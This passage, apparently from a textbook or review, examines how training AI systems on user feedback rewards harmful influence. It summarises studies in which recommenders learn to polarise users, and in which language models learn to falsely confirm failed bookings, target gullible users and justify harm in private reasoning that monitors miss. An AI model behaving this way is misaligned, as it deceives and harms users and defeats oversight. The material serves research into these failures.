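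This result remains theoretical, though the researchers point to earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. Both approaches need an automatic detector of agreement, and the constraint also requires engineers to know which users are mistaken. That is feasible for factual questions but much harder when a user describes a quarrel with a friend. The detector is another proxy, so a policy could learn to endorse a belief in ways the detector misses, such as selective framing. The constraint also only stops sycophancy from increasing, which is a modest aim if Yang and colleagues are right that much of it is present before preference training.

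### A held-out reward model as an alarm

Engineers can also train a second reward model on separate data, never optimise against it, and compare the two models' scores as the policy trains. If the first model's score keeps rising while the second's levels off or falls, the policy is probably exploiting errors specific to the first model. A similar comparison, between win rates on two sets of prompts, showed early signs of a problem with version 12 of Meta's chatbot characters.

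The held-out model is a good check when its errors are independent of the optimised model's. In the normal-error example, outputs that score 3 on the optimised model have an average true value of 1.5, and they also average 1.5 on the held-out model. If the models share half of their error variance, the held-out average rises to 2.25 while the true average stays at 1.5, so comparing the two models' scores reveals only half of the overestimate. The held-out model also stops being an independent check if engineers repeatedly use it to choose between versions, because they are then selecting for its errors too.

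A second model trained on users' ratings helps little with errors that come from the users themselves. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking the final system against held-out human judgements, along with adversarial prompts and safety tests. Those judgements are most informative when the judges have no stake in the answer and can check the facts. OpenAI's expert testers came closer to meeting these conditions than the users in its A/B tests did, and the company has since committed to blocking a launch over concerns like the testers' even when the A/B results look good.

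## Systems that influence the users who rate them

A reward model can predict users' ratings perfectly and still train a harmful policy, because a policy can earn good ratings by deceiving users or changing what they want. Suppose an assistant fails to book a flight but tells the user that the booking went through. A user who can't see the error will probably give a thumbs-up.

| Reply | Predicted rating | Actual rating | Benefit |
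|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful padding that the reward model overrates | High | Low | Low |
| A false confirmation | High | High | Negative |
| An honest report of the error | Low | Low | Positive |

The padding exploits an error in the reward model, and engineers can find that error by asking users to rate a few padded replies. New ratings don't expose the false confirmation, because users do like it. A larger reward model, an ensemble or a held-out reward model would also score it highly. The false confirmation is an example of feedback gaming, which means getting good ratings by influencing or deceiving raters instead of serving them.

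### Why long horizons can reward changing people's tastes

Later rewards in sequential reinforcement learning depend on what the user has come to like by then. Unlike a bandit, a policy trained this way can therefore earn more reward by changing the user's tastes.

Suppose a user clicks on 40% of the varied news that a recommender shows. The recommender could switch to partisan clips, which the user at first clicks on only 20% of the time. After ten clips, the user's taste has changed, and the rate rises to 60%.

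| Recommendations counted | Clicks with varied news | Clicks with partisan clips |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 20 | 8 | 8 |
| 100 | 40 | 56 |

With a discount factor γ and no end date, the switch increases the total discounted reward if γ¹⁰ is above 0.5, or γ is above about 0.93. The reward would be the same if the recommender had spent those ten recommendations introducing the user to jazz.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call the harmful version of this influence user tampering. They trace a causal path from a recommendation to the user's opinions, then to later clicks, and then to the reward. A policy exploits this path if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make if recommendations did not affect what users want.

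To see whether a standard algorithm would do this, they simulated a recommender that recommends 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the other two kinds. Showing partisan users articles from the opposing side makes them more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

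The trained policy treated left-wing users in three stages:

1. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing and centrist articles and observed the reaction.
2. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles. These got few clicks but strengthened the user's left-wing leaning.
3. In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing articles, which the user now clicked on more often.

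It did the reverse with right-wing users and gave centrists what they already liked, since it had no way to polarise them. It used the same strategy on simulated users that were not part of its training.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation shows that an algorithm rewarded only for clicks can discover the polarising effect and use it. They built that effect into their simulated users, so the simulation can't show that real users would respond this way. The polarising strategy earned little more reward than a crude policy that recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with the most-clicked source. Training still settled on the polarising strategy in every repeated run.

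Researchers had already proposed ways to stop a policy from altering its own reward function. Most of these don't help here, because the policy changes the user and leaves the reward function the same (a click still earns the same reward). One method that could apply is to reward the recommender according to a model of the user's original tastes. But a user who became interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the recommender would keep getting recommendations based on an outdated model.

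### Choosing a baseline for legitimate change

Any rule against shifting users' tastes needs a baseline, an account of how those tastes would have changed without the system's influence. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried two baselines, the user's initial tastes and the tastes the user would develop if the recommender chose at random. They call the changes under random recommendations natural preference shifts.

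Their method first learns from old logs how users' tastes change in response to what they see. It then simulates a new recommender before launch and estimates how much users would value its choices if they still had their baseline tastes. A recommender that has changed users' tastes scores badly on this measure, even though it scores well by their new tastes. The researchers used these scores to evaluate recommenders and also included them, equally weighted, in the training reward.

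The table shows the results for simulated users. The short-sighted recommenders optimised only the next reaction.

| Value of the recommended items, judged by | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Short-sighted, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| The user's initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

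Without a penalty, planning over a long horizon raised engagement by 31%, but the recommended items would have had no value to users with their original tastes. The short-horizon recommender also shifted tastes, though less, so shortening the horizon only reduces the problem. The penalty kept users much closer to both baselines but reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, though few companies would agree with them.

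The penalised recommender's good scores are partly circular because the researchers trained it on the same measures they used to judge it. A company would also have to estimate users' tastes. In the simulation, the estimates correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but they could overrate a harmful system. One unpenalised recommender scored 7.17 in total by the estimates but 3.36 by the simulated users' actual tastes. The researchers also designed the simulation so that a recommender would benefit from shifting users' tastes.

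Neither the user's initial tastes nor a random feed is a neutral baseline. Judging by initial tastes penalises a recommender that helps someone discover jazz, but not one that feeds an existing compulsion. A random feed also influences people, and hardly anyone would choose one. Carroll and colleagues' ideal is a user who could take in all the available content and choose freely, but no such user exists to supply data. The baselines are therefore more useful as warnings than as targets. A large departure from both is a reason for people to check what has changed, though some of the changes will turn out to be good.

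### Raters who see only part of the work

Deceiving a user can be easier than changing their tastes, especially when the user can't see what the system did. For example, people who rate ChatGPT's answers usually haven't read the web pages it drew on. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes the effects of training on such ratings.

In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages, while the rater sees only a log. Suppose, with invented values, that a successful installation is worth 10 to the user, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −7 because the user doesn't know anything needs fixing. Not trying is worth 0. Half of all attempts succeed, and a success looks the same whether or not the agent suppresses errors. A hidden failure leaves nothing in the log, so the rater can't tell it from not trying. If the rater thinks an empty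 log has a 20% chance of hiding a failure, they value it at 0.2 × (−7) = −1.4.

| | True average value | Average value in the rater's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent shows errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Agent hides errors | 1.5 | 4.3 |

Training on these ratings teaches the agent to hide errors, and would do so with any rater who put the chance of a hidden failure below 5/7 (about 71%).

The general result rests on a simple identity:

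rated value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

If the policy that ratings favour differs from the truly best policy in both rated and true value, it has a higher rated value and a lower true value. Raters must therefore overestimate it more than the best policy, or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. For example, an agent overjustifies if it fills the log with details the user doesn't want, because the rater might otherwise mistake a silent success for not trying.

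The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and that comparisons are unlimited. It also takes as given the rater's beliefs about what they cannot see. A perfectly rational rater who knew exactly how the policy behaved would not be fooled.

Engineers who know what raters believe can try to correct for those beliefs. In four small tests where ordinary training failed, training with this correction found the best policy three times, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. Real raters' beliefs vary and nobody records them, so showing raters more of the work is more practical. Even a perfect model of the rater can leave the right reward undetermined, as in the example of hidden errors.

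### Assistants trained on simulated thumbs

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, the agent could choose only from a few prepared actions. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model would find deceptive or manipulative replies by itself. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety. The model talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave it positive or negative ratings. The researchers then trained it on those ratings with KTO and repeated the process.

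| Setting | What pleased the simulated users | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for something harmful they wanted to do | To encourage it |
| Booking | Not hearing about a booking error they couldn't see | To claim success, or to talk them out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | Going ahead and enjoying it at first | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
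| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These habits appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had mostly behaved well. Similar changes occurred in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging self-destructive behaviour, so the team repeated the therapy setting with a mixed population. Most users preferred sound advice, but a minority, whose background notes suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the assistant learned to encourage such behaviour in them while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It also did so when the notes didn't describe the minority as gullible.

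The other 98% of users offer little protection because the assistant can respond differently to different people. Under the KL-penalised objective, for instance, the best policy for one prompt depends only on the rewards for that prompt. A small group supplies fewer examples, which slows learning, but good ratings from everyone else don't discourage harmful replies to that group as long as the assistant can tell the groups apart.

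For the same reason, users are easier to game than annotators. An assistant usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. But a user's messages, and any stored memory of earlier ones, show what that person likes to hear.

### Safeguards that missed or displaced the harm

Targeted behaviour is hard to find. If an assistant misbehaves in 2% of conversations, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing no examples, and a benchmark without the cues that trigger the behaviour will never reveal it. Williams and colleagues ran two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity on their models. Many of the harmful models scored about the same as before training, and the model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference.

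They also tried two safeguards during training:

- **Adding safety data.** They mixed in examples from public safety datasets, up to 75% of the training data. In the therapy setting, this barely reduced the harmful behaviour but did improve the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was.
- **Filtering conversations.** A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations that it judged harmful. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking setting, it stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings. The assistant instead learned to put users off booking, which is harder to recognise as deception.

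The filter caught much of the open encouragement and agreement in the therapy and political settings, but some borderline conversations got through. Training on those was enough to make the assistant behave harmfully most of the time.

Reading the assistant's reasoning would not have been a reliable check either. When made to reason privately before answering, a trained model almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, so a monitor looking for stated bad intentions would have missed most of these cases.

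### Are simulated users a fair test?

The researchers' prompts determined what pleased the simulated users, so the good ratings for harmful replies are unsurprising. Williams and colleagues concede that the feedback is unrealistic in places, especially in the setting with risky actions, but argue that only a small minority of real users needs to react this way for the problem to arise. They add that testing such training on the public would be costly and possibly unethical, and note that Wen and colleagues had found similar effects in people.

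The point about minorities answers doubts about how many gameable users exist, but it is less convincing about how clear a signal their ratings would provide. Simulated users rate every conversation by the same rule, while real users rate rarely and inconsistently. If 2% of users were gameable and they rated one answer in a thousand, the rate at which users of Meta's assistant give hearts, a million answers would include only about 20 ratings from them. The largest assistants produce enough answers to collect many thousands of these ratings, but they would be mixed with noise that the simulation left out.

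Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the study with people, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they used one reward model trained on public votes between chatbots and another trained on judgements of this task. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the results. Readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, and the students had ten minutes to test a program.

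| | Questions, public votes | Questions, task-specific judgements | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Judgements that were mistaken, before and after training | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were correct. With the task-specific reward, readers judged correctness less accurately than chance. The trained models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, and they wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests people thought to try.

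These figures now need heavy qualification. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The other experiments may still be valid, but the study no longer provides the confirmation in humans that Williams and colleagues wanted. Carroll also helped lead the simulated-user study, which makes the criticism more credible. The critics don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

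A later experiment provides better evidence that people can give higher ratings to an AI that misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. Both kinds of conversation changed people's beliefs substantially. Participants rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative, and they trusted AI more afterwards. Training a policy on those ratings would push it towards promoting conspiracy theories.

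The researchers told the AI which side to take, so the experiment doesn't show that training alone would lead an assistant to promote the theories. The experiment also suggests a remedy, since instructing the AI to use only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting them. Later corrections reversed the false beliefs.

Users gave a thumbs-up to some Claude conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, and an update to GPT-4o made it flatter users. Both cases suggest that user approval can reward harmful influence, but neither establishes that an assistant learned to pick out vulnerable users.

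### How far sustained influence works on people

The recommender simulations assume that a system can gradually change what people think or like. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people who used a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

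| | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Equivalent shift on a yes/no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect. AI can clearly persuade people when they discuss an issue with it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that it beat championship debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. But a chatbot can't make its users spend time debating economic policy. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of large-scale AI persuasion outside studies.

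*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days. Conversations designed to strengthen those beliefs did not do so. This casts some doubt on the idea that systems can easily make people more partisan, although a feed of articles may work differently from a chat.

The eight-week experiment is good evidence against the fear that an everyday assistant could talk users out of their political views without their noticing. It is weaker evidence about recommenders, which choose what users see and can introduce subjects users haven't raised. The experiment also tested arguments against what people already believed, whereas a system optimized for approval will more often give users answers they want to hear.

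Systems also have difficulty learning to produce small effects. Without adjusting for people's earlier views, an A/B test would need about 13,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.034 standard deviations. A large platform has that many users, but its training algorithm would also have to connect rare ratings with replies from weeks before. In contrast, a false confirmation gets a thumbs-up immediately. For assistants trained on single replies, deception and flattery within one conversation are therefore a more immediate risk than slow changes in what people believe.

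## Ways to collect feedback closer to users' benefit

A user who gets a false flight confirmation may give it a thumbs-up immediately, but would rate it much lower after discovering the error at the airport. KL penalties and ensembles do little to correct for that misleading thumbs-up. Developers can instead ask for feedback later, ask a different question, have someone else judge the answer, or let users state their goals.

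### Asking once the outcome is known

A travel assistant could ask for a rating after the trip. The user would then know whether the booking existed, but fewer people respond that long after a chat, and training has to wait for the ratings.

Liang, Hu and colleagues avoid the wait by simulating the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, mainly studied a shopping chatbot. The customer has one requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can learn about the products only from the chatbot, which sees their full specifications. Training works as follows:

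1. The chatbot answers a simulated customer's questions about three products.
2. The customer, played by a language model, buys one of them or nothing.
3. A world model, here the same language model, simulates the result. The television might turn out not to have 8K.
4. The simulated customer, who now knows the result, compares two such conversations and picks the better service.
5. The chatbot trains on 10,000 of these comparisons, using DPO or a reward model.

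The researchers scored each purchase separately for its true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the cheapest suitable product's price divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when a suitable TV costs $800 scores 0.8. If no TV has 8K but the chatbot claims that one does, a customer who believes it buys the TV and leaves happy, but scores −1 instead of the 0 for buying nothing.

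When the simulated customers rated the chatbot before learning the result, training raised their satisfaction but pushed true utility below zero, and the chatbot learned to invent features. When they rated it after learning the result, both satisfaction and utility rose.

Then 200 people shopped with one of two trained chatbots and rated it before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

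| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returning the purchase) | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test based on immediate ratings could not have told these chatbots apart, although the first chatbot's customers did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. The purchases were imaginary and the chatbots' replies were written in advance, so the gap may be a different size in a real shop. People who bought nothing also received no further information, so they would have had no reason to lower their second rating of a chatbot that wrongly talked them out of a good purchase.

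The method depends on how accurately its simulator predicts outcomes. In the shop, the result follows from the product's specifications, but to judge advice about giving a colleague an ultimatum, a simulator would have to predict how the colleague reacts. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's mistakes are less dangerous than a user's misplaced hopes, because engineers can keep the conversation out of its input so that the chatbot can't inflate its predictions. That removes the reward for deception, but not the reward for advice whose results the simulator overestimates. If it assumes that ultimatums work 70% of the time when they work 30% of the time, training will favour ultimatums. Developers could catch such errors by comparing simulated outcomes with what a small sample of users later report.

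### Survey questions about more than the moment

Companies that run large recommenders can survey their users. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes surveying viewers on how well a video matched their interests. According to viewers, only 48.3% of the videos that Meta's earlier rules had classed as matching did match. A small model trained on the survey answers raised this share to 63.2%. In an A/B test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose 5.4%, low ones fell 6.8% and total engagement rose 5.2%.

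A video can match someone's interests and still waste their time, so the wording of a survey question matters. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), also from Meta, compared three questions, each with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers from 18 countries. It tested how much the answers to each question helped a model predict whether the user would return the next day.

| Survey answer given to the model | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
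|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Whether the video was worth the user's time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Whether it matched the user's interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| Whether the user would return for more posts like it | 83.0% | 76.0% |

The team used the last question to adjust the ranking. A second model predicts the probability p that a user would answer it positively for each video. Videos with p above 0.76 get a fixed boost, those with p below 0.38 lose points in proportion to the shortfall, and the rest keep their score. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, while reported content fell by 1.4% and "not interested" taps fell by 2.6%.

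People who intend to return are, unsurprisingly, more likely to do so. The result doesn't make "worth your time" a worse measure of benefit. Someone who says a video was not worth watching but opens the app again the next morning may be the user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, whose impulsive self keeps watching. A company that chooses survey questions by how well they predict retention will discard the ones that could reveal a problem, because their answers disagree with engagement.

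Questions about single videos can also miss problems with a whole session. A user might find each of six late-night videos worth watching but still feel the evening was wasted. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) distinguishes item-level surveys from user-level ones, which ask about a session, a day or a week. A user-level survey can capture dissatisfaction with the evening, but it doesn't identify which video should have been left out, so it is easier to use in an A/B test than as a training reward. An assistant could similarly ask whether users had finished what they came to do, though this would miss any fault they hadn't yet noticed.

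### Feeds ranked by something other than engagement

Platforms control their own ranking, but researchers can use a browser extension to change what volunteers see. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest such experiment, altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 Americans for up to six months around the 2024 election. A control group kept the ordinary ranking, and everyone else got one of five alternatives. One promoted constructive posts, a second also demoted toxic ones, a third challenged political stereotypes, a fourth favoured posts likely to appeal to both parties, and a fifth added reliable news. The table gives the average effect of all five.

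| Outcome | Change against the ordinary feeds |
|---|---|
| Index of hostility between parties | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Gap in warmth towards own and other party (100-point scale) | −1.5 points |
| Index of good experiences on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
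| Wellbeing | No detectable change |

The time results are useful for a company worried about its revenue, since the losses were small and X gained time. The fall in hostility would be weak evidence by itself, because the team tested ten main outcomes, and ten independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. But an earlier experiment points the same way. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, raised or lowered the number of hostile and antidemocratic posts that 1,256 X users saw. This moved feelings towards the other party by about two points out of 100. The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, also found that people who saw fewer such posts reported about 5 points less anger while scrolling, with no significant difference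 in mood after the experiment.

Changes that reduced hostility sometimes worsened users' experience. Adding news reduced hostility by 0.044 standard deviations but lowered the experience index by 0.068. Promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones reduced hostility by 0.042 without significantly lowering the experience index. A platform should therefore test the two outcomes separately, especially because calmer politics benefits everyone and the individual user may not notice the benefit.

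The failure to detect an effect on wellbeing is only weak evidence that there was none, because even leaving a platform has a small effect. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, found that people who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 standard deviations more on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for one week. For Instagram, the difference was 0.041. If a better ranking had a tenth of the Facebook effect, an experiment that didn't adjust for earlier wellbeing would need about 436,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

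Time saved is not a substitute measure of benefit either. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) reports four experiments in which researchers asked young adults to keep their daily use under half an hour or an hour, and found no gain in mental health. Most participants exceeded the limit, so the experiments tested the effect of asking people to cut back more than the effect of cutting back.

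Reranking experiments also leave out ranking's effect on the people who write posts. Clementson argues that writers learn from ranking what spreads, which changes what everyone can read (*Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, 2026). Partly for this reason, Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a whole platform changed its ranking. Their experiment also couldn't alter feeds on phones, where most people use social media.

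### Judging answers against written principles

As well as collecting user feedback, a developer can list what a good answer should do, such as correct any factual error that affects the user's decision, and have annotators or a language model check answers against the list. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, trains a reward model on judgements that a language model makes in this way.

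The developer can then count an answer's rating only if the answer is accurate. Under this rule, a false booking confirmation loses to an honest report of the error, however much users like the false confirmation. The judge must be able to check the booking system, because the two replies may look equally plausible.

Badly written principles can bring flattery back. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model turn individual values into marking schemes without mentioning sycophancy. The scheme for supportiveness penalised answers that challenge the user's position. The scheme for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

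The team picked 20 values likely to cause this problem. They trained a small Llama model on each scheme, and on an opposite version that de-emphasized the value, then counted how often the models agreed with users when they should have objected.

| Training steps | Extra inappropriate agreement with the value emphasised |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 percentage points |
| 250 | 1.1 |
| 500 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 |

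At the end of training, the rates were 39.9% with the values emphasised, 36.9% with them played down and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The effect was modest, and 20 values chosen at random moved agreement in both directions. But the effect was still growing when training stopped, so a developer should test each principle by training on it as well as by reading it.

The instructions given to human judges matter too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three public collections of comparisons for cases where the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 23.4 percentage points more often than the rejected answer was. In Community Alignment, which recruits annotators in five countries to study differences in values, the rejected answer was more often the agreeable one,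 by 2.3 points. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people who wrote the prompt are more lenient towards agreement, but the collections also differ in their prompts and answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the prompt.

### Who decides what counts as good

Written principles shift part of the decision about what to reward from users to whoever writes the principles, usually the developer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), the first public draft of the company's rules for its models' behaviour, was meant to guide researchers and the people who label training data. Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* welcomed the draft because outsiders could now tell whether an odd behaviour was intended or a side effect of training. Users still don't decide what the principles say, but publication lets them object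 to specific ones.

Governments can also choose the default feed. *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Australia's government is moving to make chronological feeds the default. In a poll described in YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, Americans preferred chronological feeds by 46% to 26%, but the heaviest users preferred algorithmic ones by 44% to 38%. A default would still leave those users a choice. It is doubtful that the change would do much good, since chronological feeds had no effect on political attitudes in earlier Facebook and Instagram experiments cited by Stray and colleagues.

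KGI's *Better Feeds* (2025), by a group of experts on recommenders, proposes that platforms publish the weights in their rankings and the measures they use to judge their own product teams, that adults choose between recommenders, and that minors get one designed for long-term value. Responsibility for assistants should be divided in the same way, with experts and published rules settling accuracy and safety, and users settling the rest.

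### User controls and personal reward models

The most direct control is to let people state what they want. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested this on people's own X feeds. Users give weights to basic human values, a language model labels the values each post expresses, and the feed is sorted to match. In the first experiment, people could recognise the feeds as reflecting a chosen value, but this doesn't show that they were better off with them. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) asked young adults to arrange news feeds for imagined people with stated values, and recommends ranking by stated values as a complement to engagement. Controls also don't help people who never open the settings.

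A personal reward model learns the adjustment from each user's own feedback:

reward for user u = shared score + [n / (n + k)] × personal adjustment.

Here n is the number of ratings the user has given, and k sets how slowly the adjustment gains weight as ratings accumulate. With k = 20, the adjustment has a weight of 20% after five ratings and 80% after eighty. Most users rate so rarely that their reward would stay close to the shared one, unless engineers also use stated preferences or a summary of past conversations.

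Averaging feedback across users can leave both experts and beginners with a middling answer. Personalisation can correct this, but it can also remove a protection that averaging provides. Suppose 30% of the people who ask a health question hold the same mistaken belief.

| Answer | Approval from those who hold the belief | Approval from the others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms the belief | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.41 |
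| Corrects the belief | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.65 |

A shared reward model favours the correction for everybody. A personal one favours the false answer for precisely the people who need the correction.

Knowing about a user makes assistants more likely to agree with them inappropriately, even without a personal reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages that invited undue agreement, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the invented user who sent them. The profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the user. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the question.

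*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links stored user profiles to more agreement with the user, and recommends that personalisation do more than mirror the user. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether assistants with memory accept false claims about what they remember. Given these results, a profile can reasonably change an answer's length, level and examples, and which of the user's goals it serves, but the standard for whether a claim is true should be the same for everyone.

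### What developers say they optimise for

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published after the company withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, puts less weight on time spent or clicks than on whether users leave "having done what you came for". The company said that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was working on measures of long-term usefulness. It also planned to have ChatGPT help users think through personal dilemmas, such as whether to leave a partner, rather than decide for them. More than 90 physicians helped OpenAI write criteria for judging difficult conversations.

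The statement describes these aims but documents little of the training behind them. It doesn't explain how the use of feedback changed or whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings still count towards the reward. OpenAI does say it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that they come back to what is useful. People also come back to what flatters them, as they did in the A/B tests of the withdrawn update, so this measure would have favoured that update.

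Meta says it aims to show people Reels they "genuinely care about". The survey model's prediction is one of several inputs to the ranking and gives videos a modest boost or demotion, and the company cites retention and engagement as evidence of success. Survey answers therefore adjust a system built on engagement. *Facebook Reels AI system*, Meta's description for the public, says that reels predicted to provide more value appear higher, which is true only if "value" means whatever the combined inputs predict.

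Pinterest's *A better internet is possible* says that the company ranks by deliberate actions, such as saving a post, and that this brings up how-to videos instead of conspiracy theories. A save is probably better evidence of value than a view, but it still only records an intention, and many people save recipes they never cook.

### Which remedy addresses which defect

A remedy for one defect can make another worse. The table covers the five defects of user feedback.

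| Remedy | Error | Selection | Scarcity | Delay | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking users later | Fewer premature verdicts | Often worse, as fewer people answer | Worse | Has to wait | Helps if the user sees the outcome |
| Simulated hindsight | Depends on the simulator | Can cover every answer | Helps | Helps | Removes the reward for false promises |
| Reflective surveys | Helps if the question is well chosen | Still needs weighting | Few answers | Helps only with questions about longer periods | Little help if users don't notice |
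| Ranking posts by content | Adds the classifier's errors | Can score every post | Helps | No help | Less reward for provoking clicks |
| Written principles | Helps where facts can be checked | Can cover every answer | Helps | No direct help | Helps if the judge sees more than the user |
| User controls | Reduces harm from averaging | Reaches only people who use them | Helps a little | No help | Little help |
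| Personal reward models | Reduces harm from averaging | Favours people who rate often | Worse, as each user has few ratings | No help | Can make flattery more exact |

Simulated hindsight and written principles can score any number of answers, so they suit training. Later ratings and reflective surveys are usually too sparse to train on alone, but they come from the people affected, so they are a good check on whether the simulator and the principles are right.
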